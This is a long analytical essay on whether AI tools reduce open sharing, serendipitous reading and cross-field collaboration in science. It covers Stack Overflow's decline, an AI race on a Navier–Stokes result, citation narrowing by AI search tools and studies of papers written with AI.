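Weekly posts on Stack Overflow, the leading question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about 16 percent relative to comparison sites after ChatGPT's release, according to *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023). The comparison sites were similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then worse at mathematics than at programming. Some people on these sites presumably used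 ChatGPT anyway, in which case the true effect was larger.

*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) used a simpler before-and-after count and found that questions with an accepted answer, meaning one the asker had marked as solving the problem, fell by 26 percent, from 212,775 to 157,187. It had no comparison site, so some of the decline might have happened even without ChatGPT.

The loss would matter less if only easy questions had disappeared, since they probably lead to fewer surprises. Easy questions seem to have declined more. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of AI in software development, cites work by Quinn and Gutt on a site where activity dropped after ChatGPT's release while the questions became more complex. But questions can become more complex on average even when hard ones are disappearing too. Suppose a site gets 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones a week, then loses half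 of the easy ones and a quarter of the hard ones. Hard questions rise from 20 to 27 percent of the total, even though there are five fewer of them each week.

Whether people ask ChatGPT instead of posting a question publicly depends on the topic as well as the difficulty. ChatGPT seems to have replaced Stack Overflow most readily for programming languages that were common in its training data. In 2023, people with questions about obscure tools often still needed a human expert. Current models can answer many more of those questions, so the early figures probably understate the decline in public questions.

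*Beyond Code* cites a 2024 study by Burtch, Lee and Chen, which found that ChatGPT reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on the discussion site Reddit. Stronger social bonds on Reddit may explain the difference. People go there partly to talk to others who share their interests, and a chatbot's answer doesn't satisfy that wish. Stack Overflow discourages small talk, so someone who already has an answer has little reason to visit.

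On MathOverflow, where mathematicians post research-level questions, many contributors know each other by reputation, which may keep them coming back. Their questions were also once too hard for AI. Tao wrote that working on them with AI was still less efficient than using pen and paper, but he expected that AI might soon be able to handle a fair share of the easier ones. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Users of a mathematics forum now have almost as much reason to ask an AI assistant as Stack Overflow's users do, so the forum would no longer make a good comparison for Stack Overflow.

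### What a public problem can attract

Researchers who post their questions publicly can get answers from unexpected sources. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of these problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, but nobody had connected the solution to the list. A mathematician who kept one of those problems in a private notebook could have worked on it for months without learning that it had been solved.

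In December 2025, a member of the Lean community (2025), whose users write computer-checkable proofs, quoted Tao on a problem that several people had tackled together. Tao was struck by how much the work had depended on "a diverse set of people, literature, and tools", which included AI tools. These tools can make sharing a problem in public more productive, because a stranger who notices it can now do more with it.

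### A rumour about Navier–Stokes

AI assistants can also make a public problem riskier for the person who hoped to solve it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether their solutions always stay smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent about a year on closely related problems with AI models from several companies, and had a breakthrough on August 15, 2026.

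OpenAI heard rumours on September 1 that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, according to its own account, quoted in Willison (2026). It responded by setting an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. About 88 hours after the first AI agents started, they had shown that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. OpenAI announced the proof on September 8, about 12 hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own results. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the pair had wanted more time to write up their work readably, but hurried once word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers, calling it "AI slop".

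The rumour was inaccurate, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved the prize problem, but it still made the attempt look worthwhile. Willison compares this with computer security, where people who hear that a program has an unpatched flaw can now send AI agents to find it. They only need to know that a search is likely to succeed, not where the flaw is.

OpenAI says nobody there saw the pair's work before its release and the proofs differ significantly. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so a similar approach does not necessarily mean that anyone copied.

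On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026) warned that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" could now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project had reached its potential. Researchers might therefore stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science. This concern is about researchers telling each other less even if they meet as often as before, whereas his earlier one was about losing chance meetings.

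The warning depends on good problems being scarce, even though anybody can invent a new problem. Tao compares this to a country surrounded by sea but short of drinking water. Anybody can ask for some absurdly distant digit of pi, but working it out would teach nobody anything. A good problem requires a new idea but isn't hopelessly hard, and it connects to other questions. If AI makes problems easy to solve, finding a good one becomes the valuable part of research, and a researcher can reveal such a problem in one sentence.

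Three days before the warning, Tao had proposed that AI companies compete to announce new mathematical insights instead of solutions. That might reduce the incentive to act on rumours. The winner of a race to a solution is clear because a computer can check a proof within hours, but people need time to decide whether an insight is new or useful. The proposal also depends on companies giving up a kind of publicity that has benefited them.

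### How other mathematicians responded

Antonio Auffinger reports in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that he saw changes within two weeks. Colleagues told him they would stop posting papers on the preprint site arXiv, and trainees were rushing papers online in case others quickly carried out strategies from earlier work. He also started advising his own students to be extra careful about sharing work in progress.

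Fear is leading some of these people to publish later and others sooner. The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of how much researchers withhold, especially as AI makes papers faster to write. A better measure would be how often people describe unfinished work in talks or list open questions at the end of a paper. Auffinger's examples come from one person's circle in the weeks after a dramatic event, so they show that some mathematicians have become more guarded, but not that mathematicians in general have.

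András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, doubts that mathematics was ever that open. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he writes that he has always thought twice before discussing his ideas. Honest listeners may offer advice or become collaborators, but others take the idea, sometimes unknowingly, because they have forgotten the conversation by the time they "independently" rediscover it. If many mathematicians were already this careful, there was less open discussion for AI to reduce.

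Juhász also opposes reserving problems for humans, because the public benefits from a solution whoever finds it. This is a fair argument against banning AI from mathematics, but it doesn't address Tao's warning about what researchers will do without a ban.

The worry about credit is widespread. Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They describe how mathematicians spread their ideas through talks, private discussions and careful writing, and complain that rushed AI announcements leave no time to cite the people whose work they build on. Junior researchers have the most to lose, because they need moderately hard problems to build expertise and show what they can do. According to EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior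 Researchers' Work* (2026), Tao said in October that a large release of AI-developed mathematics had disrupted some of their projects without warning.

Some researchers also wonder whether they can safely discuss unpublished work with AI assistants. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts this question at the centre of the dispute. In *No. 025* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, Torres (2026) reports that Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun suspected their conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to an OpenAI proof on another subject. Even an unfounded suspicion could change what researchers tell AI assistants, and might lead some to go back to discussing their ideas with colleagues, though probably with those they trust most.

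One group has responded by sharing more questions in public. Colbrook (2026), in *AIM*, invites mathematicians to add to a public list of open problems in applied mathematics and to solve them with or without AI. The organisers are offering students and early-career researchers prizes for the best explanations of solutions, and say being first doesn't matter.

### When sharing pays

A researcher with an unfinished idea has to weigh the help that sharing might bring against the risk of being overtaken. If being first is all that counts, sharing pays when:

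*chance of solving it with help × (1 − added risk of being overtaken) > chance of solving it alone*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem alone and a 70 percent chance with help, provided nobody else solves it first. If sharing the problem adds a 10 percent risk of being overtaken, the chance of success with help is 0.9 × 70, or 63 percent, so sharing is better. If faster AI raises that risk to 40 percent, the chance drops to 42 percent, and keeping quiet is better. The two options are equal at a risk of about 29 percent.

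AI also changes how much help is worth.

| Who has AI | Chance alone | Chance with help, if not overtaken | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 70% | 29% |
| Mainly the researcher | 65% | 75% | 13% |
| The researcher and the helpers | 65% | 95% | 32% |

If AI mostly makes researchers better at working alone, other people have less to add, and even a small risk is enough to justify not sharing. If AI also makes strangers' help much better, sharing can be more attractive than it was before AI. Colbrook's project makes the most sense in the second case.

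Speed matters mainly when some researchers work faster than others. Those who can finish a project in a week have little to fear from rivals who need a month. But Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their breakthrough 23 days after making it, while OpenAI's agents took about 105 hours to find and check a proof. An effort of that length could have been run five times in a row in those 23 days. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, which few rivals could pay, although a less famous problem should cost far less.

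A researcher who keeps quiet can still be overtaken, because a company may work on the problem without hearing any rumour. For the researcher in the second row of the table, suppose the risk of being overtaken is 40 percent if they say nothing and 46 percent if they share. Their chance of being first is then 39 percent if they say nothing and 40.5 percent if they share and get help, so they may as well share. Secrecy helps most with questions that nobody else has thought to ask, which Tao considers scarce and which are also the most likely to surprise someone in casual conversation.

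A researcher worried about rumours would probably be more guarded with acquaintances than with close colleagues, because acquaintances spread news further, which also makes them useful for finding ideas. The researcher might still discuss unfinished ideas with close colleagues but tell a visitor from another department only about finished work. People from different departments would then talk as often as before, but they would share fewer ideas that the listener could help develop.

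Auffinger suspects that mathematicians could be open partly because turning even a full outline into a proof took so much effort. If that protection is disappearing, better rules about credit might replace some of it. Torres reports computer scientist Lance Fortnow's observation that computer-checked proofs now serve as timestamps in disputes over who was first. These timestamps protect finished proofs but do little for someone who has only a good question. Auffinger points instead to the Human Genome Project, whose Bermuda Principles called for the rapid release of DNA sequences. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement was meant to ensure that data producers received recognition, and it gave responsibilities to funders as well as data users. Auffinger does not know what the equivalent for mathematics would be.

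## Do AI search tools narrow what researchers read?

Researchers also get unexpected ideas from articles by people they will never meet, and many now use AI to find articles. An AI search tool could narrow their reading by supplying only what they asked for, or by sending everybody to the same famous papers. People had a similar worry when journals moved online.

The best-known study of that change is *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), by the sociologist James Evans. He combined a database of 34 million articles and their citations with records of which journal issues were available online between 1998 and 2005. As more issues went online, researchers cited newer work and concentrated their citations on fewer articles and journals. Each additional year of a journal's issues available online was associated with a 14 percent drop in the number of different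 articles cited, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a blog about academic publishing.

Evans blamed the tools that came with online access. Readers could follow links to related articles and sort results by relevance or citations, which steered them towards what others were already reading. Print indexes listed little more than titles and authors, so people had to leaf through many articles they weren't looking for. In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Online Research* (2008), Evans calls this "poor indexing" one of the chief values of a print library.

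If the 14 percent drop compounds, five more years online would roughly halve the number of different articles cited. A change that large should show up in citations as a whole, but Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, found the opposite. The most-cited 24 percent of medical papers from 1990 received 80 percent of the citations to that year's papers. For papers from 2005, the share was 33 percent. Citations also spread out in the natural and social sciences, though not in the humanities.

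Larivière and colleagues did not measure online availability, so Evans could still be right about its effect. Online access might have narrowed citations while something else, such as longer reference lists, had a larger effect in the opposite direction. As The Scholarly Kitchen pointed out, both results make sense in theory. People copy each other's choices when they are short of time, but they also use more of the literature when it is easier to get.

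Later studies mostly favour the critics. *Rise of the Rest* (2014), a Google study, found that the share of citations going to journals outside the ten most cited in their subject rose from 27 percent in 1995 to 47 percent in 2013. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2014) reports that researchers increasingly cited articles at least ten years old, which also goes against Evans.

Part of the disagreement comes from how people count papers that nobody cites. Suppose five of ten papers receive four citations each and the other five receive none. In a later group of ten, five receive six citations each and the other five receive one each. Across all ten papers, citations have become less concentrated, because the top five's share has dropped from 100 to 86 percent. But among papers with at least one citation, citations have become more concentrated, because the five cited papers in the first group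 had equal shares.

Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found the same reversal in real data from 1980 to 2020. When they worked backwards from reference lists, citation inequality rose by 4 to 7 percent if they left out uncited papers, and fell if they included them. Including them seems right here, because a measure of narrowing should count papers that go from no readers to a few. But Kozlowski and colleagues attribute the decline in uncited papers to the growing role of Asia and Europe in research, so the decline isn't evidence that search tools broadened reading.

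Citations are also an imperfect record of reading. The Wilson Quarterly describes a Cornell University study in which people read free articles much more often than paywalled ones, but did not cite them more. An article can change how somebody thinks about a problem without appearing in their references. Open Access News (2008) suggested that researchers might have been looking at more articles while citing fewer.

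### What appears beside the answer

Librarians have long known that some readers want more than the item they came for. Many patrons still like to browse the shelves, according to Wink, and library suppliers sell digital imitations such as Ex Libris's Virtual Shelf. Wink regards serendipity as a strategy that searchers can cultivate. Its success depends on what readers see next to the item they wanted.

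| Way of looking | What appears beside the thing requested | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Print journal | The rest of the issue | What the journal was ready to publish that month |
| Library shelf | Books on neighbouring subjects | The cataloguing system |
| Keyword search | Other articles that match the same words | The ranking, which may favour well-cited or recent work |
| AI answer from memory | Perhaps a few references | What was common in the training data |
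| AI answer with live search | The references in a written report | The tool's queries, its access and its selection from the results |

In a print journal, the articles printed near the one a reader looks up are unrelated to the reader's question, which makes them surprising but mostly useless. Search results are closer to the question, but readers still see the titles they reject, and an unexpected one may catch their eye. An AI research tool does most of this filtering without showing readers the titles.

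For *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) gave Asta, a free research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, ten questions about the study of science. Asta typically retrieved about 250 passages, but its reports cited an average of about 27 papers, and users can't see everything it left out.

An AI answer can also hide the fact that no real answer was found. Wink suggests that librarians show students how to change their research question when a search turns up nothing, but with AI, people can nearly always get "something shaped like an answer". One commenter added that original research often starts with a gap in the literature, which a smooth summary conceals.

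A reader can still ask an assistant what people in other fields have written about a problem, which they couldn't learn from any journal issue, but they have to think of asking.

### What models cite from memory

A language model can suggest references without searching, using only what it learned in training. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models' reference lists strongly favoured highly cited work and prestigious venues.

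Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields. Depending on the model, the median real paper they suggested had between 359 and 1,133 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields. This comparison isn't quite fair, because Naser's prompts asked for "influential" or "seminal" work. A helpful colleague would also have named well-known papers. (The colleague would probably not have made any up, whereas between 11 and 57 percent of the models' references could not be matched to a real paper.)

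A better test compares the papers AI models cite with those researchers cite when making the same point. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models to fill the gaps with real papers. The papers the models chose had up to 4.5 times as many citations as those the researchers had chosen. The gap was largest when a model cited a paper to support a claim. It was much smaller when a model cited a paper to disagree with it, and two models chose slightly less-cited papers than the researchers did in those cases. The models also wrote fewer critical citations, so a reader who relied on them would come across fewer disputes.

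Liu and colleagues found that the models chose older papers than researchers did, while Algaba and colleagues found a preference for newer ones. A model's training data can't include papers that appeared after its training, which would explain some of the preference for older work in a test built from new articles. But Liu and colleagues found the same pattern among papers that could have been in the training data.

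In one respect the models' suggestions were broader. Researchers cited their own or a direct co-author's work in 7 to 10 percent of cases, while the models suggested such work in less than 2 percent. The models also suggested authors who were further away in the co-authorship network. This could increase contact between separate groups, but the models received each paper's title without its authors' names, so they could hardly have favoured the authors' collaborators. Some of those collaborators' papers may also have been the most relevant. A researcher who accepts a model's suggestions will probably read more work by strangers, though mainly by those who tend to be well known.

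### Readers who came from Bing

The best evidence on what researchers do with AI suggests that AI search tools do not narrow what they read. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used records of 246 million views and downloads on the preprint site arXiv, including which search engine had sent each reader. They compared how what Bing users opened changed after the launch with how it changed for users of Google, which had no such chatbot at the time.

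Relative to Google users, Bing users opened books 26 percent more often after the chatbot's launch. The papers they opened were also about two months newer and had fewer citations. Many Bing users presumably never used the chatbot, in which case its effect on those who did was larger than these figures. But the chatbot may have attracted new users to Bing who already had different reading habits.

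Kusumegi and colleagues then looked at what researchers cited after they appeared to start using AI to write. They became 12 percent more likely to cite books. The work they cited was about four and a half months newer, and its citation impact was about 2 percent lower. Except for the increase in citing books, these changes are small. They give some evidence that AI did not push researchers towards famous work, but weaker evidence that it greatly broadened their reading.

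Newer work isn't obviously more varied, either. Evans treated a shift towards newer articles as a sign of narrowing, while Kusumegi and colleagues treat such a shift as a sign of diversity. New papers have also had less time to collect citations, which may partly explain the lower citation counts.

Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the changes. They identified AI users from the wording of abstracts, but someone who uses a chatbot to polish their English may still find papers without AI. The analysis covered only references the team could confirm were real, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026). The data end in June 2024, before research agents could spend several minutes searching and then write a cited report.

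These results are compatible with the tests of model memory. Bing's chatbot searched the web, so it could find papers too obscure or too new for a model to produce from memory. People also choose which links to open, and a researcher who already knows the famous papers will skip them and open the unfamiliar ones.

### Agents that do the searching

Live search makes AI tools less dependent on memory, but they can still miss many relevant articles. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. A careful human search had already found 102. The best tool found 42 of them and the worst found 7. Together, the five tools found 78 percent of the articles published since 2020, but only 48 percent of those from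 1995 to 2019.

Most of the gap was due to access. With a university library login, OpenAI's Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. Codex then found older and newer articles about equally well, though Claude Code still missed most articles from before 2000. Some barriers affected only machines. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Without the login, the agent found none of the society's 11 articles, although a student with a web browser could have read nearly all of them.

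Until AI search tools have the same access to paywalled papers as their users, they will favour open and recent papers, even if the models improve. They may also favour popular papers, because some developers design them to. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a medical tool, RefAI, that ranks papers partly by their citations and the journal's impact. In 2008, Evans blamed this kind of ranking for narrowing what researchers cite.

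Asta's results were more mixed than such a ranking would suggest. In the first round of Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa's test, 56 of the 262 references Asta gave had more than 100 citations, but 28 had none. A model working from memory would be unlikely to suggest many papers that nobody has cited. The test used only ten questions on one subject, however, so the results may not hold for other subjects.

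Agents can also search far more thoroughly than most people would. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) tested a system that reads a whole paper, writes its own queries and follows the references in what it finds. The system found roughly ten times the share of relevant papers that simple keyword searches found. But following references leads to work that somebody has already cited, so this method may be better at covering a known literature than at finding neglected work.

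What an agent finds first can affect what it reads afterwards. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on two fairly small models the same medical studies in different orders. The researchers scored each study from −1 to 1 according to which side of a question it supported. Putting one side's studies first instead of the other's changed the average score of what the agents read by about 0.24. People also follow up whatever they find first, so the agents may be no worse than the searchers they replace. But someone who reads only the finished report is unlikely to notice which direction the search took.

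### One researcher's reading and everybody's

AI could broaden each researcher's reading and still narrow what researchers read as a group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 researchers reads 20 papers a month, of which 5 are read by everybody and 15 by nobody else in the group. Together they cover 1,505 papers. With an AI tool, each reads 40 papers, but 30 are the same for everybody and only 10 are read by nobody else. Each researcher now reads twice as much, but the group covers 1,030 papers, about a third fewer. Two of them meeting over coffee would have less to tell each other, because each would have read only 10 papers that the other hadn't, down from 15.

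The averages from Bing can't rule out that readers' choices became more alike. If the chatbot had sent every reader to the same little-known book, the averages would still have suggested a move away from famous work. Larivière and colleagues measured citations across whole fields, which is more relevant here, but their data end long before AI assistants appeared.

Naser's test gives some idea of how similar the suggestions are. For most pairs of models, 15 to 25 percent of the distinct titles they produced appeared in both lists. Two equally long lists with a 20 percent overlap share a third of their titles. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which come from the same company, had a 54 percent overlap. Models rarely invent the same title, so the overlap among real papers was probably higher.

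Live search seems to spread attention more widely. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa report that Asta's answers to 113,000 queries contained about 4 million citations to some 2 million publications, an average of about two per publication. That is reassuring, but a small group of papers could still be cited constantly, and most of the queries were presumably about different subjects, which would also keep the average low.

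Asking the same question twice doesn't always produce the same reading list. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa put each of their questions to Asta twice, four days apart. For a question about open-access publishing, only 13 of the 38 papers cited the first time appeared again, while for a question about research evaluation, 21 of 22 did. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa see this instability as a problem because nobody can reproduce such a search. It may be partly useful for a research community, though, since colleagues who ask the same question could end up reading different papers.

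## Has science become narrower or less collaborative since AI tools spread?

If researchers who use AI read the same papers and consult fewer people, their own papers should eventually become more alike, and fewer of their co-authors should come from other fields. Several teams have looked for these changes in large collections of papers, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One warns that AI is narrowing science, another finds that scientists are entering new fields unusually often, and a third finds that most trends have continued as before.

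### Papers that use AI as a method

The warning comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. Nature published the final version in 2026. One of the team, James Evans, argued in 2008 that online journals had narrowed what researchers cite. The team trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and applied it to 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. The model identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent, as using AI.

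"AI" here covers far more than chat assistants. It includes support vector machines, a decades-old technique for sorting data into categories, and the neural networks that became popular for analysing images in the 2010s. A biologist who uses ChatGPT every day but doesn't mention AI in the paper's abstract counts as a non-user.

Hao and colleagues measured how wide a range of subjects a set of papers covers by representing each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI-assisted papers from a field and measured the distance from the group's centre to the most remote paper. They did this 1,000 times, and did the same for papers written without AI. The typical distance was 4.63 percent shorter for the AI-assisted papers. The same pattern appeared in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

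Each of these distances is set by a single remote paper, but a second measure, which accounts for how all the papers are spread out, also showed AI papers clustering together. A more serious problem is that papers with a method in common share vocabulary and references, which would bring their points closer together even if they addressed different questions. Papers that all used the same kind of microscope might look narrow for the same reason.

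The figure also doesn't show that science as a whole covers 4.63 percent less ground, although the paper's abstract describes it roughly that way. Suppose a field studies 100 topics, and 50 new AI papers all concern the same 10. Those papers cover less ground than 50 ordinary ones would, but the field still covers 100 topics. The field narrows only if the people who wrote the AI papers would otherwise have worked on other topics and nobody replaces them there.

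The other headline result is that AI papers draw 22 percent less "follow-on engagement". This is easy to misread as a fall in conversation, but it is about citations. Hao and colleagues took all the papers that cite a given paper and asked how many of them also cite each other:

*engagement = citations among the citing papers / number of pairs of citing papers*

Ten papers that cite the same paper make 45 pairs. If there are 10 citations among them, engagement is 22 percent, and a 22 percent drop would leave about 8 citations. Hao and colleagues call the groups around popular AI papers "lonely crowds", because many people build on the same work without building on each other's. This missed contact could lead people to duplicate work without knowing it.

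But popularity alone can lower this score. If 20 papers cite the original and there are 20 citations among them, the average number of citations per paper is the same as before, but there are now 190 pairs and engagement is only 10.5 percent. AI papers receive nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers. Hao and colleagues' description of the measure doesn't mention adjusting for this, so some of the gap may simply reflect the larger number of citing papers. They also found that the papers citing an AI paper cover a 3.46 percent wider range of topics than those citing other papers, which doesn't look like narrowing.

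Hao and colleagues think AI papers cluster because AI needs data. Researchers use AI more on topics whose papers mention data more, and this correlation was 0.24 up to 2014 and has been 0.43 since 2023. If Hao and colleagues are right, researchers are concentrating on subjects with big datasets and neglecting those with little data, such as how natural phenomena began. This would be bad for science, but it has little to do with colleagues talking less. It also might not apply to chat assistants, which researchers can use to discuss subjects that have no dataset.

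It is hard to know how much of any difference is due to AI, because researchers who use it already differed from those who don't. Researchers who had adopted AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who hadn't. But when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, those who took up AI in their third year were publishing only 9.6 percent more than the others by their tenth year. They acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, but they found that the narrowing persists among topics with similar amounts of data, funding and citations.

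They also repeated their main analyses on the 4.8 million papers published since 2023 and found the same patterns, with weaker statistical support. But even this check only picks up papers that mention AI in the title or abstract.

### AI papers that combine unusual sources

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, studied similar papers and reached a more positive conclusion. They compared 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that didn't, all from 2004 to 2024. One of their measures was based on whether a paper cites journals that other papers rarely cite together. After adjusting for field, year, team size and reference list length, AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth of their field on this measure.

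This is good news to the extent that unusual combinations of sources reflect unusual combinations of ideas, as they surely sometimes do. But an ecologist who runs photographs through a ready-made image classifier will cite both ecology journals and computer science conferences, and the paper will score well even if the ecologist never talked to a computer scientist or had a very new idea. Papers that simply applied existing AI tools had the largest advantage, at 19.1 points.

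A second measure is whether a paper introduces a new phrase that somebody later reuses. The AI papers were only 5.0 points ahead on this measure, and without the adjustments they were slightly behind the others. Papers that only applied a tool were 2.3 points ahead, while those that modified an AI model for a problem in their own field were 10.2 points ahead. Modifying a model presumably takes more contact with people who understand it, though Ding and colleagues had no data on that. They suggest that relying less on peers "could lower opportunities for serendipitous recombination", but they didn't test this.

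### Scientists who move into new fields

In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the careers of 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, and sorted their papers into 26 broad fields.

The share of these scientists who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4 percent in 2022 to 35.5 percent in 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have fallen to about 29 percent. The share of their collaborators from other fields also rose, from 40.9 to 43.7 percent. In 2025 the average scientist's collaborators came from 5.2 fields, compared with the 4.4 expected from the earlier trend. If AI assistants had been cutting researchers off from other fields on a large scale, we would expect these numbers to have fallen.

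Part of the rise could come from how Zheng and colleagues chose the scientists. Each scientist needed at least three papers in the biomedical database from 2023 to 2025, but only three from all the years before 2022. This favours people who published more recently, and each extra paper is another chance to enter a new field. If each paper has a 10 percent chance of landing in a new field, someone with three papers in a year has a 27 percent chance of entering at least one, and someone with four has a 34 percent chance. Zheng and colleagues report that the rise remains when they adjust for the number of papers and compare each scientist with their own past, so this can't be the whole explanation.

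The increase was uneven. Zheng and colleagues also measured how much each paper's references differed from what its author had cited in the previous three years. After 2022, this difference grew for experienced researchers but barely changed for junior ones. This is a little surprising, because junior researchers show more signs of writing with AI. Zheng and colleagues suggest that established scientists have the contacts and freedom to act on what the tools make possible, while junior ones need to become known for something. If so, people who already have a network may benefit most from using an AI assistant to explore.

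To study AI use more directly, Zheng and colleagues estimated how much of each paper resembled AI writing, based on its wording. This doesn't measure whether a scientist asked AI for ideas, but the researchers cite a survey in which people who wrote with AI were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely as others to use it for other research tasks. They then compared 244,062 scientists with strong signs of AI writing with 211,911 who had almost none, matching them by field, career stage, productivity and type of country.

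Detecting AI writing is not very reliable. Bianchini and Coroama tried two detection methods for their study of research teams and dropped both, partly because the methods flagged papers from before chatbots existed. Zheng and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging over several papers per scientist and counting someone as a heavy user only if their score is at least three times the pre-2023 level.

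The heavy users had worked in more fields than the others for years before 2022, and the gap grew afterward. Scientists who already worked in more fields seem to have taken up AI writing more readily, and may then have branched out further.

Scientists whose collaborators come from many fields usually publish in many fields too. The finding most relevant to chance exchange is that this link was weaker among the heavy users of AI writing and weakened further after 2022. One reading is that an assistant now gives them some of the knowledge of other fields that they used to get from collaborators. That would be a kind of substitution, although co-authors mostly bring expertise that somebody looked for rather than unexpected ideas.

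However, heavy users had slightly more collaborators than light users after 2022, and a larger share of their collaborators came from other fields. If AI replaces some of what collaborators do, these scientists have come to need collaborators less for breadth, but they have not worked with fewer of them.

### Who thinks of the idea

Having co-authors from other fields doesn't guarantee that everyone discusses the idea. Bianchini and Coroama looked at a better indication of this, the contribution statements in 117,211 PLOS ONE papers. In 2018 and 2019, the average paper credited about two-thirds of its authors with work on the idea or the method. By 2025 the share was 2.6 percentage points lower than in 2022, after adjusting for field and team characteristics. For teams of six, that is one fewer person credited with this work in roughly every six papers. The share credited with writing fell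 by a similar amount, while the share credited with work on data and code ended at about its earlier level.

Co-authors' roles also overlapped less. Bianchini and Coroama measured overlap by dividing the number of tasks that two co-authors shared by the number that either of them did. If one person worked on the idea, the data and the writing, and the other on the idea, the writing and the experiments, they shared two of four tasks, for a score of 0.5. The average score fell by 0.018 between 2022 and 2025. Overlap had been rising until 2022, so the fall returned it to roughly its pre-pandemic level. The plain averages were 0.520 for 2018–2019 and 0.518 for 2024–2025.

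Bianchini and Coroama found the changes mainly in newly formed teams, and little sign of them in established ones. Their abstract describes new teams as ones whose members have no prior collaboration ties, but their methods count any team as new unless exactly the same people have published together before. Three researchers who have published with the same fourth co-author for ten years become a "new" team the first time they publish without that person. About 87 percent of the papers come from new teams in this sense, so the result is little evidence about how strangers work together. It may only mean that people divide the work anew whenever a team's membership changes.

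A lasting shift to remote work also seems a reasonable explanation for at least part of the changes. Many papers published in 2023 or 2024 must have begun in 2021 or 2022, when a lot of researchers were still working from home. Lin, Frey and Wu found that scientists help to conceive the research less often in remote teams than in onsite ones, and the difference is more than four times the drop in PLOS ONE. Remote work, too, might affect new teams most, since people who already know each other can more easily develop an idea over video. Bianchini and Coroama, however, say they know of no development besides AI tools that could plausibly account for the size and timing of the changes.

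Zheng and colleagues also found less overlap between co-authors' roles after 2022, in 137,120 papers with contribution statements. But nearly 94 percent of those papers come from PLOS journals, so the two studies must have many papers in common, and this one adds little independent evidence.

### Whole fields before and after ChatGPT

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for changes across entire disciplines. They analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences.

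They measured variety by picking random pairs of papers and comparing the technical terms in each. A pair scores 0 if both use the same terms equally often and 1 if they have no terms in common. The average for a discipline is always close to 1, because two random papers are rarely on similar topics, but a falling average means papers are becoming more alike.

In mathematics and physics, the average hardly changed. In computer science, it fell throughout the decade as more people worked on deep learning, and the decline slowed after 2022. A researcher who compared only 2021 with 2025 could easily have blamed ChatGPT for a trend that began long before its release.

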